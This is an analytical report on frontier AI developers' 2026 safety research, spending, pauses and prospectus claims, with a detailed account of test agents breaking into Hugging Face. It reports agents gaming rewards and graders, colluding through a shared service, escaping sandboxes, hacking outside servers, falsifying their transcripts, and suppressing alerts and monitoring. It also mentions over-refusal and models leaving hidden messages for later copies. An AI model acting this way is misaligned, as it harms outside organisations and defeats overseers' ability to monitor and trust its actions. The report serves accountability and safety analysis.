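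This research is also less directly connected to products than Anthropic's classifiers were. The experiment used special versions of o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI separately trained GPT-5 to be less deceptive, and added two related problems to its Preparedness Framework: deliberate underperformance in tests and attempts to undermine safeguards.

Apollo led the evaluations and had limited access to the models' hidden reasoning, which outsiders seldom get. This makes the work more credible than a purely internal study. But Apollo also built training environments for the project, so its evaluations were not independent.

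### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a model gets a good score during reinforcement learning without doing what its developer wanted. For example, a coding model might change a test so that its faulty program passes. Companies have commercial reasons to fix this, because customers don't want software that only appears to work. They would probably have done much of this work even without concern about catastrophic risk.

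The fixes usually change training. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossible or poorly specified, and to cope better when its working environment broke. OpenAI called these measures imperfect. Anthropic looks for training environments that reward bad behaviour and repairs or removes them.

The evidence that such changes make models safer is mixed. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during tests, Anthropic investigated a related fault it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. The company could not find a single cause, but found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the fault on a test it had kept out of training, and that its newest models had the lowest rates.

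Anthropic also recreated part of one incident as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is a big improvement, but 30% would be an alarming rate for a system with access to real computers. The result is also hard to interpret, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, so fixes that worked on one generation may not be enough for the next. It has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the incidents.

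### Automated alignment researchers

If safety problems get harder with each generation of AI, human researchers may not be able to keep up. In August 2026 Anthropic published an attempt to have AI do part of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) gave AI agents ten faults to reduce.

| Fault | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
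| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
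| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, chose a method, wrote it up and trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt. The score on each benchmark was:

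share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

If training raised a model's rate of honest behavior from 60% to 90%, the method closed 75% of the gap to 100% (0.3 ÷ 0.4). The researchers combined three to five benchmarks for each fault using a geometric mean, so a method that failed completely on any one of them scored zero for that fault. Because a model can avoid many faults by becoming useless, they also rejected methods that clearly damaged its general abilities.

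The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten faults. Their best methods also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. An hour of work cost about $4 for the agents and $150 for a human.

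The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't claim it was fair. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how well it worked, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. When scores are partly random, the best of 150 will also look better than it is. The experiment is better evidence that easily repeated trial and error works on these faults than that Claude has better ideas than people.

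The agents' methods have been tested on an early version of a product, but it is unclear whether any released product uses them. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its usual alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. It also found that the agents had tried to cheat, which is one of the faults they were supposed to fix, in 39 of about 1,600 records of their work (2.4%).

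Anthropic has released the software for running the agents, and outsiders can repeat the experiments on the small models at modest cost, which is rare for research from a frontier developer.

It is less clear whether this approach can handle the faults that could cause a catastrophe. The researchers chose these ten because benchmarks for them already existed. Nobody has a benchmark for a superhuman system that hides its intentions, so an agent has no score to improve. Judging which research is worth doing also remains difficult for AI. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a model Anthropic tested on judging safety research proposals agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases.

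### GPT-6 Astra's alignment scores

OpenAI has gone further in applying its research to a model it sells. It strengthened its alignment training during its two-week pause after the attack on Hugging Face. For Astra, it also changed the mix of pre-training material and how it graded the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning.

The resulting scores are impressive. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based partly on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra 0%.

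Astra also resists prompt injection better, partly because OpenAI trained it against an automated attacker that its researchers developed. In the company's tests, the share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, an attacker's chance of getting through at least once in ten tries would have fallen from 32% to 2%.

If a model scores 0% by failing none of 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and a company might run it millions of times. OpenAI also wrote the test after learning how its earlier agents had failed. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how its tests related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The improvement also did not carry over reliably to the next update, GPT-6.1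 Astra, which OpenAI scrapped partly because it did not keep to what users had authorised.

OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This makes the good scores less reassuring, because researchers rely heavily on written reasoning to tell whether a model is behaving well for the right reasons.

Outside evaluators contributed tests to Astra's system card, but the coding simulation and the test based on Hugging Face were OpenAI's own.

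### Do better scores mean less catastrophe?

A better score on a misalignment test means a lower risk of catastrophe only if the test resembles the situations in which a catastrophe could begin. The evidence from 2026 is not encouraging. Anthropic admits that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as it later found in Claude Mythos 5. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. The company has now added one, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. These tests should help prevent the same accident, but the next one may arise in a situation they don't cover.

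Anthropic also criticised tests that only count refusals of single questions, in a paper published on 13 November. According to Kumari, the company pointed out that a model can refuse at first and give way after several follow-up questions, or earn a high safety score by refusing harmless requests. Companies still do most of this testing themselves, so outsiders often learn that a test is weak only when its designers admit it.

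Even with better tests, a model's failure rate could fall while its total number of failures rose. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but customers trust it more and give it five times as many tasks, total failures rise by 150%. The failures may also become more serious, since a model that can break into well-protected systems can do more damage in one bad run than an older model could in many. For the risk of catastrophe to fall, failure rates have to drop faster than use and capability grow, and the companies' published scores measure only failure rates.

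## What companies spend and give up for safety

A company that takes safety seriously has to give it people, computing power and time that could otherwise go into more capable products. Large sacrifices of this kind are costly signals, so they are better evidence of commitment than published scores, but they are weaker evidence of results because a company can waste what it spends on safety.

### Staff

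In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many of their employees worked on safety. The companies would not say, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety, according to the column, which Mint republished. The four companies together had more than 11,000 employees, so at most about 3.4% were safety staff.

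Glass.ai's count could be too high or too low. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", people who report bugs for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts. It also included staff whose work has little to do with catastrophic risk, such as those trying to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. But it would have missed anyone whose safety work left no trace online.

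OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low. Anthropic said that safety was part of every key team's work, and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 "materially understates" how many Anthropic employees reduce risks from advanced AI. This is plausible, given how many engineers it took to turn the company's jailbreak research into working filters. But the companies could easily have settled the matter by publishing their own figures, which they again declined to do. Even if the true total were three times the estimate, about nine in ten employees would be working on something else.

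A small team can still achieve a lot. At DeepMind, a company of about 4,000 people, about a dozen did most of the work on protein folding that won its chief executive a Nobel Prize. A safety team's authority may matter more than its size, and is even harder to see from outside. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

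Anthropic has since moved more people into this work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that by the end of November the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. That would more than double the safety staff Glass.ai counted. Anthropic says it already had more safety staff than Glass.ai counted, so by its own account the proportional increase must be smaller.

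### Computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after both of the team's leaders had left. Fortune reported at the time that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

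The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI already had. As its total grew, OpenAI could have kept the promise while devoting a rapidly shrinking share of its computing power to safety. For example, if a company sets aside 20 of its 100 units of computing power for safety and then triples its total every year, those 20 units are 6.7% of the total after one year and 2.2% after two.

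OpenAI gained publicity and recruits from the pledge in 2023. It published no schedule or accounts, so outsiders depended on leaks to learn whether it was keeping the pledge. An uncommitted company could make the same pledge at almost no cost.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July had gone to safety work, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. This can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%. Anthropic's figure describes computing power it had already used, but it covers only one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety.

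The Indian Express (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If all of that had gone to research, and the July week was typical, the 6% used for safety research would have cost about $540 million. The real figure must be well below that, since much of the computing power served customers. The $540 million excludes salaries and the filters and monitors that run on finished products, so it does not cover everything Anthropic spends on safety.

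### Pauses after the break-ins

Time may be the biggest sacrifice a developer can make, because its rivals keep working. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI paused again in September, and Anthropic postponed a training run in November.

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
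|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Sales of existing models, then the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
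| Anthropic, summer | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Other development, with updated models on 1 September |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects and sales of existing models |

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. The Press Trust of India reported that it came after an agent in a training run got past the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests it had resumed at least some of the paused work, but the release does not show when, or whether all of it has restarted.

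The companies also added safeguards that outlast the pauses. OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and stop the model automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic built something similar. An automatic stop is useful because nobody has to persuade a manager to interrupt an expensive training run.

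These pauses probably made the companies safer, but they are weak evidence of the companies' motives. A company whose agents have just attacked another business has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and a second attack, so even one that cared only about money might pause for two weeks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that models from Google and Meta also broke into outside companies, but mentions no training pause at either. If neither paused, OpenAI and Anthropic did more than the minimum.

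Anthropic was also making its products less restrictive at about this time. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's September models would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions. Customers had complained about refusals of legitimate requests. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the filters had become more accurate or just more lenient. Greater accuracy would improve the products without reducing safety, but if Anthropic had only made the filters more lenient, it was passing some of the risk to the public to win customers before it sold shares.

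### The training run Anthropic postponed

Anthropic's delay to its next model is better evidence of commitment because, by the company's account, no incident forced it. Dario Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (November essay, quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He promised to extend it if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

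The delay could be expensive. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion from July to September, or about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose that the new model would raise revenue by 10%, and that starting six weeks late means releasing it six weeks late. Anthropic would then lose:

6 × $1.3 billion × 0.1 = $0.78 billion

Anthropic would lose more from the pause if customers switched to a rival and stayed there, but much less if it could use the idle chips for something equally profitable. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pre-training one generation of models and would spend the time refining them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably blow the whistle.

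Outsiders can't check the schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary by a software developer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The developer still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

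In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was protecting its technology from theft. In the essay, Amodei gave the same reason and also cited alignment. Better security reduces catastrophic risk, since a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. A company with no commitment to safety might well delay a model just to protect that property.

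Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that investors approved of the delay or that it cost Anthropic nothing, because index funds had to buy the shares that day as MSCI added the company to its indexes. The cost Anthropic's managers expected when they made the decision is also more relevant to their motives than what happened afterwards. They apparently decided before the company went public, when a delay might have lowered the price of its shares.

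A six-week delay is also small compared with Anthropic's recent speedup. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, a company working at double speed for the rest of the year would still make about 1.8 times as much progress that year as it did the year before. The delay does give safety staff more time with the next model.

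That month, Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards and limited internal use of one model during testing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. So some models it had already trained were waiting for approval, in addition to the one it had not begun to train. But it had announced new versions of two products, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

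Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help build more capable ones. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Tech Trenches notes that the company has not promised to publish a record of how it uses the new model during the wait. Producing one would take little effort and would make the promise much easier to believe.

### Why a prospectus is different from a blog post

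To sell shares to the American public, a company has to file a registration statement. Anthropic filed its own publicly on 26 October 2026 under the Securities Act of 1933. Under that law, investors can sue over a materially false statement or misleading omission in the document, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, so several sets of lawyers have a reason to check the text. An investor who sued over a blog post would usually have to show that the company had deceived people knowingly or recklessly.

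The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy. The threat of lawsuits, rather than government review, makes the document more reliable.

That threat makes a claim about the past, such as a delay of more than a month, more believable, but it makes a warning about the future less informative. A company may have to compensate investors if a risk it left out occurs, but it loses very little by mentioning an unlikely one. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

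Anthropic's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" may reflect real fear, but it also protects the company from lawsuits. The length of the warnings is only slightly better evidence of concern. In an earlier draft, risks took up roughly 80 of 261 pages (31%), compared with about 38 of 277 (14%) for SpaceX, which owns xAI. The difference could mean that Anthropic worries more about AI or that its lawyers were more cautious.

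A prospectus is also biased, because a company wants investors to believe that safety will cost them little, but wants recruits and officials to believe that it will make sacrifices. Mowshowitz (2026) notes this difference in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concludes that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The most believable facts are those that Anthropic tells both audiences, including the training delay.

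### What Anthropic told investors about restraint

Anthropic did not reveal how much it spends on safety. According to Wang and Soni, who reviewed the earlier draft, it called the work "resource-intensive" and said that the returns were unclear and that it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion on hand. It had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so its funds are limited mainly by how fast it has chosen to grow.

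Some safety measures would directly reduce Anthropic's revenue. The company estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7–2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them, so stricter enforcement would cost it a noticeable amount. It told investors that it expects this share of revenue to fall as enforcement improves. Many of the violations may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so the figure doesn't measure dangerous use.

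Anthropic said that its revenue depends on new models and that it could not stay at the frontier without releasing them steadily, according to Wang and Soni. It also warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down substantially only if the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic's core business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, the process Amodei wants the law to slow.

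Anthropic has also made future restraint more expensive. It has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $269 billion for computing power, and most of that is due even if Anthropic doesn't use the computing power. Around 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay for Claude by usage and can leave quickly. A long pause would therefore cut its income much faster than its costs.

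Perhaps most worrying for the public, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Suppose that a company worth $1 trillion could cause $10 trillion of damage, and that a safeguard would lower the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard would be worth $10 billion to society but only $1 billion to the company, which can't lose more than it has. Even a company that followed its financial interests perfectly would refuse to pay $2 billion for it.

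Anthropic's legal structure gives its leaders some freedom to give up profit for safety. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders who want faster growth would therefore find it hard to force out a cautious board. But the structure doesn't require the board to be cautious, and the founders' control protects reckless decisions too.

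### Costs that would be hard to copy

An uncommitted company could easily copy the 20% pledge or the warnings to investors. It could increase its safety headcount almost as easily by changing job titles. Moving more than 100 technical employees away from building products is harder to fake, because the employees know whether their work has changed. But Anthropic could easily and quietly reverse the move after a few months.

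Anthropic probably gave up more by holding back Claude Mythos. In an October post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". It gave up less if Mythos was also too expensive to sell widely, as Fortune (2026) suggested in April.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain commercially. The company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that, however the court case ends, it could suffer "significant reputational harm" and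 customers could delay or forgo purchases.

The Pentagon contracts were worth up to $200 million, a small amount for Anthropic, which earned $16.3 billion in six months, but the company risked losing much more in other business. It could probably have avoided most of this risk by agreeing to the government's terms. The refusal is good evidence that its leaders will accept losses for a principle. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because refusing a customer's terms is different from holding back a profitable model that the company believes it can make safe.

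Mowshowitz, a sympathetic reader, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that does it real short-term harm, and sometimes doesn't. Its next decision about the postponed model should be more informative than the first, because by January it will have public shareholders, more computing power to pay for, and rivals that have had six more weeks to catch up. If its security and alignment work is behind schedule and it extends the delay, it will be giving up something that a company uncommitted to safety would keep.

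## What the agent incidents of 2026 showed about published safety claims

In 2026, AI agents under test at several frontier developers broke into other organisations' computers. By then the developers had spent years publishing research on misbehaving models and rules for handling dangerous models, so readers can compare those publications with what happened in the developers' own test environments.

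OpenAI's case has the fullest record. The company published a technical report and let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve hidden data as proof that the attack worked. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments, called sandboxes, that were meant to keep them from contacting the internet or each other.

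Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that all the agents used the same service to install software. On 8 July one of them left a message there, and others replied. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. OpenAI found that the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

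Within hours the agents had worked out how to forge the hidden data for any task. They held off submitting it because they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine how they had obtained it. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool this check. On 11 July they turned to Hugging Face for clues about how the scoring worked, and about 700 agents took part in breaking into the company. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to get around.

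Two models took part. OpenAI already sold GPT-5.6 Sol but ran it here without its usual filters. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to cybersecurity tests.

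The damage was far from catastrophic. The agents' written reasoning is more worrying, because it shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, mostly to help the other agents' research into cheating. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused.

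### Two months of warnings

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July, as its own chronology shows.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other notes on the shared software service and used it to reach the internet | One internal team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Traced an alert to the ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
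| 4–5 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, got back onto the internet and found Hugging Face users' exposed credentials | Had not yet noticed |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Had not yet noticed |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

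Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from this record that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend. The staff who investigated the alert had worked out that agents were using the service as a message board and a route through the network, but they advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

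Eight days later, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the whole service. It fixed the specific weaknesses they had used, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI's on-call staff had known about the message board since June, but the company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it at that point, or did not see why it mattered.

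These decisions were harder than they look in hindsight. Agents do many strange things in research, most of them harmless, and stopping every odd run would stop a lot of useful work. But a safety framework is supposed to set out in advance which signs justify stopping, and in this case the decision fell to whoever was on call. OpenAI has since begun writing rules that specify the required response to particular kinds of misbehaviour.

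### Precautions that were missing

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that block requests for cyberattacks. A company can't learn much about how dangerous a model is by testing a version that refuses those requests.

That reason doesn't apply to the other gaps. Many separate tests used the same password for the software service, so agents in different sandboxes could communicate through it. Staff had no quick way to stop one type of test across the whole company. OpenAI already had programs that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it used them mainly to monitor employees' use of coding agents and much less to monitor research runs. A monitor that only raises an alarm wouldn't have affected the test results.

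OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI tuned the new system after studying this attack, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. The alert of 27 June reached the right people two weeks before the attack and did not prevent it.

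OpenAI also says the safeguards on its commercial products would have made the attack much less likely. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software surrounding its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to under 1% of its previous level. This is reassuring for customers, but it also means OpenAI ran its riskiest experiments with weaker safeguards than it gave people writing ordinary software.

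### What earlier research had predicted

Published research had described the motive for the attack quite accurately. OpenAI itself wrote about reward hacking a decade ago. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) warned that models knew their cheating went against users' intentions and cheated anyway. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that by late July 2026, METR had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major developers, and Anthropic had reported agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks. The notes that agents left for one another also had a precedent, since an early version of Claude Opus 4 had tried to leave hidden messages for later copies of itself.

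OpenAI had also published a partial remedy, which was to train GPT-5 to admit its limits when a task was impossible. However, it trained the research model behind the July attack to be highly persistent, which is almost the opposite. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model, it found that the model had increasingly probed systems it was not supposed to touch and had sometimes been rewarded for it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and got full credit.

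The research was relevant and correct, and OpenAI had even done some of it. But OpenAI did not apply the lessons from a commercial model to a research model. This is a problem for the argument that safety research spreads through the industry once someone publishes it.

Earlier work gave much less warning of the attack's scale. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. Most system cards report how often a single agent working alone misbehaves, which can be a poor guide to what thousands will do together.

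Suppose that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. A company that tests it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no escapes at all. If the company then runs 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one gets out is:

1 − 0.9999^20,000 = 0.86, or 86%

If that agent can post its method where other agents will read it, they don't have to rediscover it. The real ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents.

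Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had studied AI risk for years and still found the incident surprising. Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, she called it a "major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. California later argued in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Both could be right, because OpenAI's staff had better evidence than any outsider. By the end of June they had watched agents do most of the things that made the attack possible. A well-read outsider could have predicted that agents would cheat on an impossible test, but probably not that 700 of them would attack another company together.

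### Break-ins at other developers

Like OpenAI's models, Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during Anthropic's tests, and KTVU has reported that Google's and Meta's models did the same. Anthropic's case is the most awkward for defenders of company safety research. Anthropic publishes more of this research than most companies and has the highest-scoring framework, yet its audits of Claude Mythos 5 did not reveal how severe the problem was.

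If every leading developer had the same kind of accident, carelessness peculiar to OpenAI can't be the whole explanation, and sandboxes that were adequate for weaker models had probably become inadequate everywhere at about the same time. But the similarity also weakens the idea that published safety work distinguishes careful companies from careless ones, because Anthropic and Meta wrote very different frameworks and both lost control of agents during tests.

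Ranking the companies by how many incidents they have disclosed would be a mistake. A developer that reads millions of old transcripts will find more incidents than one that reads none, so the ranking would reward the developer that read none.

### Whether the frameworks covered tests

Safety frameworks mostly set requirements for a model's release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only when a model reaches the Critical level. The closest rule at the High level in cybersecurity calls for protections against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment". That rule caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

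It is unclear whether that rule covered the research model. OpenAI says that only a small number of its employees used the model, but the danger came from the agents, and there were a great many of them. A rule that depends on the scale of use needs to specify whether scale means the number of people or the number of agents.

A deeper problem is that a developer following a framework tests a new model to find out which safeguards it needs, so it has to run the most dangerous tests before it knows. OpenAI could have assumed the worst about any untested model. Instead, the first barrier around its agents was a set of sandboxes in which other agents had been finding weaknesses since May. In November, OpenAI set out separate protections for the stages before release.

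Public officials made a similar mistake about where the danger lay. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the company had "released" an experimental model. OpenAI had never released the model, and a law that regulated only releases would not have prevented the attack.

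### What changed after the breach

After the attack became public, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, shut down the research model, put risky agents in stronger sandboxes and cut off most routes to the internet. It also extended its monitoring of written reasoning to the training and testing of its frontier models, and paused some training while it did so. No earlier paper or system card had led to changes nearly as large.

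Under a procedure OpenAI announced in August, staff who could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false were supposed to pause the activity. California alleges that on 20 September an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI's monitors spotted this within minutes. According to IBTimes UK, the run then continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If this account is right, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting such incidents, since in July it had taken eleven days to notice that agents were on the internet, but it had improved much less at stopping them.

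It is also unclear how long monitoring will keep working. In early October OpenAI reported that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and in November it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California's complaint cites both, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

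### What the investigators could check

Much of this history relies on OpenAI's own account. METR had valuable access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. But OpenAI and METR agreed in advance on seven questions, which excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had responded. METR looked almost entirely at 7–13 July, so it did not examine the warnings of May or June in depth.

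OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where it noted otherwise. It also admits that its fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its findings. One LessWrong reader wanted OpenAI to offer the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes.

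The two reports differ on at least one important point, which is whether agents succeeded in falsifying the records of their own actions. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The companies' monitors and METR's investigators may have been using different records, which would explain the difference. METR thought the falsifications it found were small trials, and the agents left visible traces when they set them up, but METR could not rule out larger ones it had missed. OpenAI's new safeguards depend on reading what agents appear to have done, so it would be useful to know which description is correct.

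### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it.

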